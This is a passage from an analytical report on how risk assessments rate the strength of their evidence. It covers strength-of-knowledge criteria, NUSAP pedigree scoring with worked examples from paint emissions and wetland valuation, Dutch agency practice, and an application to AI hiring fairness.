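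Berner and Flage (2016), in *Strengthening quantitative risk assessments by systematic treatment of uncertain assumptions*, tested a related method on a risk assessment of a lifting operation in the oil and gas industry. The method sorts assumptions by how strongly the analysts believe they will fail, how sensitive the result is to them, and how strong the knowledge behind them is, and it recommends a treatment for each class. They adjusted the method during the test and concluded that the adjusted version gives analysts systematic guidance. The test is evidence that analysts can use the method, but checking whether it identifies the assumptions that later fail would require comparing the scores with outcomes over many assessments.

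Such a method doesn't help with assumptions that nobody has listed. Langdalen, Abrahamsen and Abrahamsen (2020), in *A new framework to identify and assess hidden assumptions*, warn that these can create false confidence in an assessment, and that the danger of missing them grows with the complexity of the situation. Their framework uses a systems approach to find them. Such an approach generally means studying how equipment, people and surroundings interact, instead of starting from the risk model and checking its inputs. For example, engineers who think about the whole plant, including winter conditions, are more likely to ask how frost affects a valve's seals.

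No search can prove that the list is complete. A thorough search may also lead to a worse grade, because finding one more simplification can be enough to rate the knowledge as weak. A reader who compares two ratings therefore needs to know how thoroughly each team searched.

### Putting numbers on the rating at nuclear plants

Bani-Mustafa, Flage and colleagues, in *An extended method for evaluating assumptions deviations in quantitative risk assessment*, turned this procedure into a calculation. Their case was a model of flood risk at a nuclear plant, built by the French electricity company EDF. They took ten assumptions from a simplified version of the model and asked EDF's experts how likely each was to be wrong, and by how much. They express the size of the error as

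D = (believed value − assumed value) / assumed value.

They then worked out the margin, μ, by which the value could rise before the calculated risk reached the safety limit. If D is larger than μ, the experts' own beliefs imply that the risk exceeds the limit.

One assumption was that analysts can estimate the chance of extreme floods by extrapolating from recorded river flows to flows that have never occurred. The experts saw a 50% chance that this was wrong, and thought the true value might be 50% higher. The margin was only about 24%, so the assumption was classed as "very critical". Three other assumptions were also very critical, and two were not critical.

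The remaining four assumptions fell in between. They were deliberately pessimistic, but the experts had only weak knowledge on which to judge them. One was that nobody can predict or filter out the debris that a flood brings. The experts thought this was probably wrong, because operators can see a river rising and clean the filters, and they had coped with such debris before.

These results don't establish whether the plant is safe, because Bani-Mustafa and colleagues chose the safety limit for illustration. They also rated the knowledge behind the judgement about extreme floods as strong, which seems generous for floods larger than any on record. They varied one assumption at a time, and left out any that concerned the structure of the model or had no numerical form. An AI safety case often depends on assumptions with no numerical form, such as whether a set of hacking puzzles resembles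 real attacks.

They combine the criteria very differently from the 2009 rule. They score five criteria from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) and take a weighted average. The weights come from experts who compared the criteria in pairs. Understanding of the phenomena has a weight of 0.42, agreement and competence have 0.16 each, and data and assumptions have 0.13 each. An average above 2.3 counts as strong, and one of 1.6 or less counts as weak.

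This solves the problem of one bad criterion dominating, but it goes too far the other way. Suppose there are no reliable data and the assumptions are gross simplifications, while the other three criteria are strong. The score is

(0.13 × 1) + (0.13 × 1) + (0.42 × 3) + (0.16 × 3) + (0.16 × 3) = 2.48,

which is still strong. Under the 2009 rule, either fault would have made it weak. With these weights, competent experts who agree with one another and believe they understand the subject can earn the top rating without any data, which is exactly when a shared mistake would be hardest to notice.

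Full models of nuclear plants can contain thousands of possible component failures, too many to rate one by one. *A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge supporting risk assessment* (2020) describes a hierarchical method for this problem. It divides strength of knowledge into three main attributes (assumptions, data and understanding of the phenomena). Expert agreement is not one of them. The method then divides these attributes into sub-attributes, and those into "leaf" attributes narrow enough to score from written guidelines.

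Analysts first work from the top down, reducing the risk model so that there are fewer elements to rate. They then work from the bottom up, scoring the leaf attributes for each element and combining the scores by weighted average, first into a score for the element and then into one for the whole model. The paper applies this method to external flooding and to events that start inside the plant.

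Such scores are useful because operators often add up the risks from different hazards as if they knew all of them equally well. *A new framework for multi-hazards risk aggregation* presents a follow-on method that combines strength of knowledge with the fidelity of the risk model to give a trustworthiness score, and uses that score when adding up the risks. But each round of averaging hides more detail. A plant could have excellent data on pump failures and almost none on extreme floods, and a reader who saw only the overall score would not know which to study next.

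### When a low probability is enough

Under Aven's decision rule, a low probability justifies accepting a risk only when the knowledge behind it is strong. Companies often accept a risk if its calculated probability is below a fixed limit, but Flage and Aven object that managers also have to consider the uncertainty factors. They add that a safety measure can be worthwhile because it reduces uncertainty, even if it hardly changes the calculated risk.

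*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a ranking from Aven (2017) that applies the same idea. An activity that could have extreme consequences is "high risk", even at a fairly small probability, if the background knowledge is moderate or weak. An activity is "low risk" only if it has no potential for serious consequences. On this ranking, a developer that accepts that its models could cause a catastrophe could not call the risk "low", however small the probability.

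Some versions of the approach automatically move a risk up one category, from low to medium or from medium to high, whenever the knowledge is weak or moderate. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that this would affect 80 of the 81 combinations of grades. It would also put a medium risk with weak evidence in the same category as a high risk with strong evidence, although it might be best to gather more evidence in the first case and to make the activity safer straight away in the second. A manager can tell the two cases apart only if the report gives the risk and the strength of knowledge separately.

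Moving a risk up a category may also count the same doubt twice, which is a practical form of the Bayesian objection. Flage and Aven would reply that P(A|K) takes the assumptions in K for granted and so leaves out any doubt about them, but this is true of only some estimates. In the earlier example of proxy tasks for AI misuse, the 0.1% estimate assumed the tasks were valid, so a weak rating would warn readers about a doubt that the number left out. The 2.1% estimate already allowed a one-in-ten chance that the tasks were invalid, so raising that risk a category for the same reason would count the doubt twice. Rating the knowledge as weak would still be reasonable if the "one in ten" was a guess. Assessors can avoid most of the confusion by stating which doubts the probability already includes.

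Double counting can also happen inside the rating. Analysts who lack data usually have to make stronger assumptions, so missing data can lower two of the grades. This lowers a weighted average twice but makes no difference under the 2009 rule, which treats one weak grade the same as four.

### The criteria in AI fairness evaluation

In August 2026 Wilson and colleagues applied the four criteria to AI evaluation, using hiring as an example. They first reviewed how researchers measure the fairness of AI hiring tools. Of 21 common measures, 20 describe how severe the unfairness is, and only one can express how likely it is. Of 28 sets of results, 21 gave single figures with no indication of how much they might vary.

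They then reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a language model, GritLM, ranked the résumés of equally qualified candidates whose names suggested different races and genders. They compared the rates at which white men and Black men were selected for the top 50, dividing the lower rate by the higher. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment, and a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination under a common rule of thumb in American employment law.

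The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% range of only 0.759 to 0.768. The share of cases that counted as discriminatory was less settled because it depended on the threshold. About 55% counted with the usual threshold of 0.8, but about 21% did with a threshold of two-thirds, which Wilson and colleagues derived from a test of statistical significance. Each percentage has a range of only a few points, and more data of the same kind would not show which threshold is right.

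Wilson and colleagues rate the knowledge as weak because the experiment greatly simplified real hiring (no human reviewed the rankings, for example) and because experts disagree on what counts as harm. Under the 2009 rule, either reason is enough for a weak rating, however many résumés the model ranked. They stress that a weak rating is not a criticism of the analysts. A careful study of a subject with little data may be better than one with plentiful data and undisclosed assumptions.

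Their appendix, however, contains an error in its table of the Flage and Aven criteria, which has one column for uncertainty and another for strength of knowledge. The row for high uncertainty lists the right conditions, such as missing data and disagreement among experts, but gives the strength of knowledge as "strong" instead of "weak". The 2009 original has no strength-of-knowledge column, so the error arose when the newer terminology was added. The main text uses the criteria correctly, but anyone who copied the table would rate the weakest evidence as strong. Goerlandt and Reniers made a similar error when quoting the original, listing phenomena that are "not well understood" as a condition for minor uncertainty. Assessors should take the criteria from the 2009 paper.

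Wilson and colleagues also propose an AI Risk Report Card, a one-page summary with separate entries for severity, variability and strength of knowledge, followed by an overall rating. They have not yet tested it on readers. Their sample card describes the harm from the hiring model as moderate, the uncertainty as high and the overall risk as "very high". But in Aven's ranking, which they reproduce, moderate consequences with weak knowledge are an example of moderate risk, and "very high" requires the potential for extreme consequences. The lowest ratio in the data was 0.04, which might count as extreme, but they do not argue this on the card. Readers can at least see that the overall rating does not follow from the severity and the strength of knowledge, because the card lists them separately.

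## NUSAP: scoring how a number was produced

Many estimates are calculated from a dozen or more inputs, some carefully measured and some guessed. A strength-of-knowledge rating usually covers the whole estimate, but NUSAP lets analysts grade each input. Funtowicz and Ravetz (1990), in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*, devised it for environmental problems, where scientists often have to give politicians a number before good data exist. The name stands for the five things to record for each number: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. Berner and Flage (2016), in *Comparing and integrating the NUSAP notational scheme*, see parallels between NUSAP and the risk-science approach, since both add a qualitative judgement to a calculated figure.

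### One forecast in five parts

In *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research*, Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz (1992) rewrote a 1980s World Resources Institute forecast that the Earth's average temperature would rise by 1.6 to 4.5 °C over 40 years.

| Part | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 3 | The central figure |
| Unit | °C | Rise in average temperature over 40 years |
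| Spread | ±50% | The range around the figure, here 1.5 to 4.5 |
| Assessment | 0.5 | A grade for reliability, from 0 to 1 |
| Pedigree | 2, 2, 2 | Scores for theory, data and acceptance, each from 0 to 4 |

On one line, this is 3 °C ± 50% [0.5] {2, 2, 2}.

The numeral and unit should show how exact a number is meant to be. If a million is a round figure, adding five to it still gives a million, not 1,000,005. An analyst using NUSAP would write "1" as the numeral and "million" as the unit to show that the figure is too rough for the five to matter.

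The assessment can be a word, such as "optimistic", but here it is a grade calculated from the pedigree. The forecast got 2 for theory because scientists had computer models of warming but no well-tested theory. It got 2 for data because most of the inputs came from indirect measurements, and 2 for acceptance because the field had competing schools. A 4 for acceptance requires agreement from "all but cranks". The grade is the total score divided by the maximum, (2 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.5.

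An estimate can have a narrow spread and still deserve a low grade. Costanza and colleagues compare spread and grade to a marksman's precision and accuracy. A marksman with a faulty sight can put every shot close together and well away from the bullseye. Anyone looking at the target can see the mistake, but researchers usually can't see the true value they are aiming at, so they have to judge the grade from experience of how such results are produced, even though they can calculate the spread from the results themselves. An estimate can also have a wide spread and a high grade, for example when good data show that the quantity really does vary a lot.

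### The pedigree matrix

Different kinds of numbers go wrong in different ways, so NUSAP users write a separate scoring table, or pedigree matrix, for each kind. The one below is for emissions data and paraphrases *Goals and use*, from a catalogue of uncertainty methods published by PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency.

| Score | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
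| 4 | Measures exactly the thing wanted | Many direct measurements, or controlled experiments | Best practice in a mature discipline | Checked over a long period against independent measurements of the same thing |
| 3 | Measures something very close to it | A few direct measurements, or uncontrolled field data | Reliable and common in a mature discipline, or best practice in a young one | Checked over a shorter period against independent measurements of something closely related |
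| 2 | Measures something different that tends to vary with it | Results from models or indirect measurements | Acceptable, but experts disagree about its reliability | Checked only against data that are not independent |
| 1 | Measures something loosely related | Educated guesses or rules of thumb | Preliminary, with unknown reliability | Checked weakly and very indirectly |
| 0 | Has no clear connection with it | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | Never checked |

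The "proxy" column covers what AI evaluators call proxy validity. The hacking test described earlier could score 4 for empirical basis, because it has ten thousand runs, but only 1 for proxy.

Subject experts do the scoring, in interviews or at a workshop. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), a review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes the usual procedure. The experts learn the method and discuss the assessment. Each expert then writes down a score and the reasons for it, and reports both to the group. They can change their scores after more discussion.

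The experts don't have to agree on their scores. A kite diagram shows the scores for one input on a polygon, with an axis for each criterion running from 0 at the centre to 4 at the corner. The lowest score any expert gave on each criterion marks the edge of a green area, the highest marks the outer edge of an amber band around it, and everything beyond is red. A wide amber band means the experts disagreed. If one expert's low score greatly shrinks the green area, a paler green shows how large it would be without that score.

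PBL recommends kite diagrams partly because they avoid averaging the experts' opinions, and says that a greener diagram means stronger support. But the amount of green also depends on the order of the criteria, so it is safer to compare the scores on each axis. Suppose the experts all give two criteria a 4 and the other two a 0. Green fills a quarter of the diagram if the 4s are on neighbouring axes, but shrinks to a line if they are on opposite axes.

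### Finding the weak input in a paint estimate

In *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, Van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues used this kind of matrix on a Dutch estimate of emissions from paint. Paint gives off volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which contribute to smog. Officials calculated the yearly total from 14 inputs, including paint sales in five sectors, the amount of imported paint, its assumed VOC percentage, and guesses about how much thinner people add.

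Experts scored the inputs and then gave a probability distribution for each. The team fed these distributions into a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with values drawn at random. The total for 1998 was 52,000 tonnes, and 95% of the results fell within 15% of it. That looks like a well-known quantity. The scores for six of the inputs suggest otherwise:

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
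|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of imported paint | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Paint sales, do-it-yourself | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Paint sales, industry | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Thinner use, industry | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| VOC percentage of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner use, do-it-yourself | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Strength is the total score divided by the maximum of 16. Eight of the 12 inputs in the full table scored 0 for validation, meaning nobody had checked them against other data. The ±15% reflects how wrong the experts thought each input might be. If they all misjudged the VOCs in imported paint in the same way, the true total could lie well outside that range.

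Like Flage and Aven's grades for uncertainty and sensitivity, the diagnostic diagram combines an input's weakness with its influence. It plots each input's strength on the horizontal axis, with weak inputs on the right, and its contribution to the uncertainty of the total on the vertical axis. Inputs in the top right are dangerous because they are both weak and influential. A strong input near the top may contribute much of the uncertainty, but probably because the quantity itself varies, which more research wouldn't change.

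On this diagram, the most problematic input was the VOC percentage of imported paint. The use of paint thinner by do-it-yourself painters had a slightly lower strength, but the team did not single it out as important, so it presumably had less effect on the total. An agency with money for one new study should therefore measure the VOCs in imported paint. Without the diagram, it might have spent the money on a better survey of sales.

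The diagram can wrongly show an input as harmless. An input's influence depends on the range that the experts gave it, and experts who know little about an input may still give it a narrow range.

In a larger test, van der Sluijs and colleagues avoided this problem when they studied TIMER, a model of the world's energy system that researchers had used to produce emissions scenarios for the UN's climate panel. They varied each of its roughly 300 variables from half to one and a half times its normal value to see which ones most affected carbon dioxide emissions. This method doesn't depend on anyone's confidence, but it treats well-known and poorly known quantities alike. They also warn that the model may represent a poorly understood process badly, and that the process might affect emissions more if it were modelled better.

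After this screening, 19 experts scored 39 of the variables. Three came close to the danger zone: changes in the structure of the economy, population growth, and improvements in energy efficiency that happen without a rise in prices.

Van Der Sluijs, Craye and colleagues (2005), in *Combining Quantitative and Qualitative Measures of Uncertainty in Model-Based Environmental Assessment*, conclude from four case studies that NUSAP works for complex models as well as simple calculations. PBL's *Strengths and limitations*, by contrast, lists NUSAP as suitable only for simple calculations with few inputs, though it also questions whether any method can deal with the uncertainty in complicated ones. The TIMER study gives some support to both views. NUSAP produced a short list of problems in a very large model, but only because the team had first set aside most of the variables.

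### Reviewing assumptions that depend on values

Many weak points in an assessment are choices that analysts can't test by changing a number. The Dutch agency publishes an Environmental Outlook every four years, with hundreds of environmental indicators. Many come from chains of computer models, in which one model's output often doesn't fit the next model's input. Analysts have to make assumptions to connect the models, and testing a different assumption may mean building a new model.

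Such choices can depend on the analyst's values. PBL distinguishes four kinds of influence: general ideas about good science, the habits of a particular discipline, social or political views, and practical limits such as time and money. *A method for the analysis of assumptions in assessments* (Kloprogge, van der Sluijs and Petersen) describes how to review assumptions with this in mind.

Analysts first reconstruct the whole calculation from documents and interviews, and list every assumption they find, including unstated ones. A workshop of experts adds any that are missing and picks the most important. The experts then score each of these from 0 to 2 on questions such as:

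- Is the assumption plausible?
- Would most other experts have made it? Would most stakeholders?
- Were there many alternatives?
- Would the analyst have chosen differently with more time or money?
- Did the analyst's own views or interests affect the choice?

They also estimate how much the assumption affects the result. Assumptions that score badly and have a large effect are the "weak links".

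Kloprogge and colleagues tried this on two indicators that the agency had already published. For the change in the length of the growing season, they found 23 assumptions, and the workshop reviewed seven. The weakest included the choice of climate model and the assumption that the agency's economic scenarios suited the purpose. For deaths and emergency hospital admissions caused by ozone, they found 24 assumptions. The published range for this indicator relied on one of the weakest, which was that all the uncertainty came from the relative risk (how much more likely people are to fall ill if they breathe the ozone).

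A low score means that another competent analyst might have chosen a different assumption and perhaps reached another result, though the original assumption may still be right. Assumption deviation risk instead measures how likely an assumption is to fail. This works well for an assumption such as "leaking gas ignites at once", which engineers can compare with real leaks, but less well for a choice between economic scenarios, because the facts may not show which is right.

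### Carrying grades through a calculation

If an analyst multiplies a well-measured number by a guess, how good is the answer? Costanza and colleagues proposed rules for working this out.

| Operation | Spread of the answer | Grade of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Add the absolute errors | Average the grades, weighted by the size of each number |
| Multiplication and division | Add the percentage errors | Take the lowest grade |

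There are two exceptions. First, subtracting nearly equal numbers magnifies their relative errors. For example, 95 ± 1 minus 92 ± 1 is 3 ± 2, so an error of about 1% becomes one of 67%. The grade therefore falls, by up to half, when the difference is small compared with the average spread. In this example the difference is three times the spread, and the grade falls by a third. Second, when two independent methods give nearly the same answer, the grade of their joint estimate can rise by up to half, because they are unlikely to agree by accident.

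Costanza and colleagues applied the rules to the yearly value of an acre of wetland in Louisiana. One method adds up the benefits. Fishing, trapping, recreation and storm protection came to about $170, with a grade of 0.6. People may also value having the wetland available in future, or simply knowing that it exists. The original study, published in 1989, had only question marks for this part. In 1992 they put it at $500 ± 50%, based on studies of other areas, with a grade of 0.2. The grade for the sum is

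(170 × 0.6 + 500 × 0.2) / 670 = 0.3.

They rounded the sum to $700. A second method, based on the solar energy that the wetland captures, also gave $700, with a grade of 0.5. They averaged the two grades to get 0.4, then raised this by half to 0.6 because the two results matched. To convert the yearly value into a present value, they divided it by a discount rate of 5%. This gives $14,000 an acre, though their table lists $15,000. Economists disagree about the right discount rate, so the rate was graded only 0.4, and the final answer was too. The final answer's spread is 30% + 50% = 80%.

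These grades show where the estimate is weak, which the original table of dollars and cents did not. But it is hard to justify raising the grade to 0.6. Most of the first $700 is the $500 guess, which Costanza and colleagues made when they had already published the energy figures. Even if that had no effect on the guess, its range was so wide that the sum could have been anywhere from about $390 to $950, so it would have agreed with almost any similar figure. (The increase happens not to affect the final grade, which would have been 0.4 anyway.)

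The rule itself has the same fault. It judges agreement by comparing the difference between two estimates with their spread, so vaguer estimates more easily count as confirming each other. For example, estimates of $400 and $700, both ±50%, are $300 apart and have an average spread of $275, so they would get the full increase.

### Whether anyone can average the scores

The main technical objection to nearly all of this arithmetic is that pedigree scores are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Arvidsson (2018), in *On the use of ordinal scoring scales in social life cycle assessment*, points out that numbering the categories 1 to 5 makes the steps between them look equal when nobody knows whether they are. Averaging validation scores, for example, assumes that the improvement from 2 to 3 is as large as the improvement from 3 to 4.

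The spacing assumed between scores can change which input looks weakest. Suppose input A scores 4, 1, 1, 1 and input B scores 2, 2, 2, 2. A looks weaker, with a total of 7 against 8. But if the step from 3 to 4 is worth three times as much as each of the others, a score of 4 should count as 6. A's total is then 9, so B looks weaker, even though the experts' judgments are the same.

Some comparisons hold however the steps are spaced. In the paint study, the figure for the amount of imported paint scored higher than the VOC percentage on all four criteria, so it comes out stronger. But the VOC percentage scored higher than industrial thinner use on empirical basis and lower on proxy and method, so the scores alone don't show which is weaker. An analyst could report the first kind of result as a finding and leave the second kind open.

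Taking the lowest score also uses only the order of the scores, but it is as severe here as in strength-of-knowledge ratings and would give eight of the 12 paint inputs a strength of 0. With averaging, paint sales in two of the sectors got a strength of 0.7 despite a validation score of 0.

Using the median avoids part of the problem, because if seven experts score the same criterion, the middle score is the same however the steps are spaced. Taking a median across different criteria is harder to defend, because it assumes that a 3 for proxy is equivalent to a 3 for validation. Benford and colleagues say that calculations that treat ordinal scores as quantities are invalid, and that NUSAP's combined medians have no theoretical basis. They still accept the medians as a relative measure of strength that can help assessors decide which uncertainties to quantify by other methods.

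Costanza and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They call the grade a "simple and suggestive index" and warn against using it in complicated, overprecise mathematics. Their own grades are too inconsistent for that. The shrimp catch scored 3, 3, 3, which works out at 0.75, but they give its grade as 0.6 in the text and 0.7 in the table. A difference that small shouldn't affect any decision. But their rules for addition and for agreement between methods treat the grades as measured quantities, so the warning applies to those rules too.

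A score can't be converted directly into a variance or any other measure of spread. A strength of 0.3, for example, doesn't show how many tonnes an emissions figure might be off by. To find out, researchers would have to check how large the errors were at each score, using many past estimates with known errors. Some databases used to measure the environmental impact of products make the conversion anyway. Ciroth, Muller and Weidema (2012), in *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, note that the formula in one such database is valid only for lognormally distributed data. They began a project to give the method a better empirical basis.

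### Who scores, how long it takes, and which criteria

The scores depend on which experts take part. PBL calls the choice of experts a possible source of bias and adds that reviews of assumptions may also be sensitive to how the facilitator runs the meeting. Involving more experts and writing clearer definitions both help, but neither removes the problem. If all the experts share a mistake, the kite diagram may show their agreement as solid green. Larger groups also tend to look worse on the diagram, since each extra expert can shrink the green area but never enlarge it. Publishing the experts' names and reasons beside their scores would at least let outsiders judge whether the group was too narrow.

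Experts may also interpret the four criteria differently. This happened when Benford and colleagues tried NUSAP with seven experts on the question of whether European children could eat too much melamine, a toxic chemical, in chocolate made with contaminated Chinese milk powder. "Influence on the result" could also mean either the effect of a change in the input's value or the effect of varying it over its whole plausible range. A poorly known input could have little influence in the first sense and a great deal in the second. Benford and colleagues conclude that experts need training and precise definitions before they start.

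A full workshop takes time because it brings together many specialists, who may spend a long while on each input. PBL says NUSAP can also be a "back of the envelope" sketch by one person, and Benford and colleagues cite a published study with only two scorers. But a quick version loses much of the workshop's value, because one person can't reveal a disagreement or notice their own blind spots. The TIMER team found a better compromise by using a computer to screen the variables first and saving the experts' time for those that mattered.

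The choice of criteria can matter as much as the scores. The 1992 matrix has a column for acceptance by other scientists, which the paint matrix replaces with one for validation. One of the paint-sales inputs scored 3, 3.5 and 4 on the other criteria and 0 on validation, which gives a strength of 0.66. Without the validation column, it would get 0.88. Choosing criteria to suit the subject is useful when the subject has its own weak points. The TIMER team, for example, added a criterion for theoretical understanding because theories of the energy system were still at an early stage. But the same freedom makes it easy for an organisation that grades its own numbers to leave out the criterion on which they score worst. Choosing and publishing the matrix before anyone sees the scores would make this much harder.

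## How evidence ratings have worked in other fields

PBL, the Dutch environmental agency whose pedigree matrix appears above, started using evidence ratings after a public scandal. In January 1999 Hans de Kwaadsteniet, a senior statistician at the institute that PBL was then part of, wrote in the newspaper *Trouw* that his employer relied too much on computer models and too little on measurements. The front-page headline was "Environmental Institute Lies and Deceives". *Simulation Uncertainty and the Challenge of Postnormal Science* (Petersen, 2006) gives an insider's account of what followed.

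De Kwaadsteniet complained that the institute's yearly environmental report made its figures look too exact. Many came from models that nobody had compared rigorously with observations, mostly because the observations were not detailed enough. Such figures would score badly for validation on the pedigree matrix. He thought the models' speed, clarity and internal consistency had misled his colleagues.

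The institute suspended him immediately. It replied that it spent a significant part of its research budget on observations and gave no policy advice when the uncertainties were too large. Its environment director, Klaas van Egmond, added that policymakers need models because measurements alone cannot link pollution to its sources. That is true, but the need for a model does not show that it has been checked.

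The affair reached parliament within days. The environment minister defended the integrity of the institute, RIVM, and gave it more money for monitoring. In return, RIVM agreed to hold more regular outside reviews and to communicate uncertainty better. It had its main models externally reviewed that same year. The extra monitoring and reviews came before RIVM had any rating scheme.

### The Dutch guidance

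The agency adopted its guidance on uncertainty in 2003. Several of its developers describe it in *Exploring the quality of evidence for complex and contested policy decisions* (van der Sluijs, Petersen and colleagues, 2008). Analysts or project managers start with a short checklist. Their answers direct them to more detailed questions, and then to a catalogue of methods that includes NUSAP. A web version produces a to-do list and a record of the session, which reviewers can check later.

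The questions cover the whole assessment, including how the analysts framed the problem, whom they consulted and which indicators they chose. The analysts also fill in a matrix that shows where the uncertainties are, whether more research could reduce them, how strong the knowledge is and how much the choices depend on values.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues illustrate the guidance with airborne fine particles. Many studies had found more illness and death where there were more particles, but nobody knew which particles did the harm, or how. Only a few studies, mostly in the United States, had followed people for a long time. A group of Dutch experts ranked uncertainty about which particles or other pollutants were responsible as the most important, ahead of uncertainty about the number of deaths.

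This uncertainty could affect policy, because regulators set limits by particle size. If soot from traffic causes most of the harm, cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations could lower particle levels without improving health much. A wider error bar on the number of deaths would not have revealed this. The example shows what the guidance can uncover, but van der Sluijs and colleagues do not report that any government changed its limits as a result.

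The agency's managers made the guidance mandatory, trained staff and set up a support unit, but five years later some projects were not using it fully. The guidance's developers saw better attitudes and clearer reports, and expected better decisions to follow. Petersen, Cath and colleagues (2011) concluded in *Post-normal science in practice at the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency* that the agency had become more open to new ways of working, but that the change was still at an early stage. The agency described the first decade of use as "fruitful" when it announced a second edition of its *Guidance for Uncertainty Assessment and Communication*. All these assessments come at least partly from people connected with the agency, and none is based on a comparison of decisions made with and without the guidance.

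### What Dutch policymakers did with the information

The agency tested the guidance on the 2005 edition of its yearly *Environmental Balance*, which had an appendix on uncertainty. *Uncertainty communication in environmental assessments* (Wardekker, van der Sluijs and colleagues, 2008) describes later workshops with seven policymakers and nine policy advisers who received the report, and a survey of 29 readers.

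The policymakers wanted only the most policy-relevant uncertainties in the main text and the rest in appendices. But all seven told the researchers they had not read the appendix on uncertainty. The sample is small, but it favoured policymakers who had helped to review drafts, so other readers were probably no more likely to have read it.

Many of the advisers wanted as much of this information as possible in the main text, because they thought policymakers overestimated how solid the report's numbers were. They were enthusiastic about a new pedigree chart, which shows the average score on each criterion along a band from red to green. It is easier to read than a kite diagram, and the order of the criteria does not change how good the result looks. About half of the survey respondents wanted such charts in the report, and 19% did not.

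The agency's estimates of ammonia emissions show why a published error range may not be enough. Between 1996 and 2002 it repeatedly recalculated its figure for emissions in 1995. The revisions were about as large as the error range it eventually published, which left out uncertainty about the method. The policymakers found the revisions confusing, and most survey respondents wanted the report to give the revisions more attention. An organisation that keeps its old estimates can use them to check its error ranges with little effort. If later figures often fall outside the earlier ranges, those ranges were too narrow.

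Participants also said that people cited uncertainty for political reasons, to support their own conclusions or undermine proposals they disliked. One policymaker, who declined to take part, called communicating uncertainty a waste of effort because people "shop selectively". Some participants worried that environmental problems looked more uncertain than economic ones only because economic reports disclosed less. An organisation that rates its evidence honestly may therefore look worse than one that says nothing, unless both have to follow the same rules.

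### One model, two uses

A more recent Dutch dispute, over nitrogen pollution, shows that the same model can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Officials use one version of the model, AERIUS Monitor, to calculate the total nitrogen that falls on nature areas, and another, AERIUS Calculator, to calculate how much comes from a single farm or building project that needs a permit.

In 2020 an official committee judged the data and models good enough for measuring and calculating nitrogen, but found the Calculator unfit for its purpose because permit decisions required more detail about small areas than the science could provide. An audit committee reached a similar view in 2024 and advised against using the Calculator for permits.

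Officials were still using it for permits in October 2025, when Petersen reviewed a critical report by the mathematician Ronald Meester for the agriculture ministry (*Review van eindverslag onderzoek Ronald Meester*, 2025). Petersen and Meester agreed that officials used the results without any margin of error. Petersen thought that a rule limiting calculations to 25 km from the source had not entirely removed this false certainty.

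They disagreed about the remedy. Meester wanted the government to stop using the models altogether. Petersen wanted to keep them, partly because scientists can calibrate the national totals against measurements, which they cannot do for individual projects. For permits, he would disregard results that round to less than 1 mole (about 14 grams) of nitrogen per hectare per year. Petersen is not neutral here, since he chaired the 2024 audit and wrote the expert opinion that supports this limit. But his distinction between the two uses is sound, and a single grade for the model would have either overstated the evidence behind the permit calculations or understated the evidence behind the national totals.

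### National risk analysis in Norway and Denmark

Since 2015, Norway's petroleum regulator has followed ideas from risk science in defining risk as the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainty. A company therefore cannot fully describe a risk with only a probability and a number of deaths. The definition does not come with a compulsory scale for rating evidence as weak, moderate or strong.

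The country's civil protection directorate rates the evidence in its national analyses of possible crises. For each scenario, analysts use criteria much like three of Flage and Aven's four (data, understanding and expert agreement), and also consider how sensitive the results are to their assumptions. The existence of the rules and ratings does not show that they have changed any decision by an oil company or a ministry.

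Denmark's National Risk Profile of 2022 contains no evidence ratings. The Danish Emergency Management Agency compiled it from the opinions of experts at other government agencies, and scored 14 types of incident, such as floods, epidemics and solar storms, for their consequences and the challenges they pose. The agency recommends the profile to public bodies and companies as a starting point for their own planning. Taarup (2025) objects in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* that readers cannot tell how strong the knowledge behind each score is.

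How much is known probably varies a great deal between threats. Denmark has long experience of coastal flooding but has had no serious space weather incident. Taarup thinks that expert opinion tends to be more speculative about threats like space weather, and that the agency may give too much weight to whatever is in the news. He points out that the 2022 profile, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, gave highly virulent diseases the most extreme consequences, although another pandemic within five years was far from certain. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores are for consequences and challenges, and a pandemic can have extreme consequences even if it is unlikely.

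His more useful point is that the experts choose what to tell the agency, the agency chooses what to publish, and readers choose what to act on. If the experts don't say how good their evidence is, the agency cannot work that out later, so it would have to collect the ratings when it collects the opinions.

Taarup warns that the missing ratings could lead organisations to prepare for the wrong threats, but he reviewed the document and did not study its readers' decisions. He also argues that whether knowledge counts as strong or weak depends more on the observer than on the evidence. If he is right, the agency would need to publish its reasons for each rating as well as adding a column of ratings.

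### Turning pedigree scores into error ranges

Life cycle assessment adds up a product's effects on the environment, from raw materials to disposal. One study can use thousands of figures, and few come with enough measurements to calculate a spread. When there are too few measurements, the ecoinvent database estimates the spread from pedigree scores.

Analysts score each figure from 1 (best) to 5 for the reliability and completeness of the source, and for how well the data match the time, place and technology of interest. Each score has an uncertainty factor, and a basic factor, U₀, depends on the type of figure. The combined factor is

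U = exp √[(ln U₀)² + (ln U₁)² + … + (ln U₅)²].

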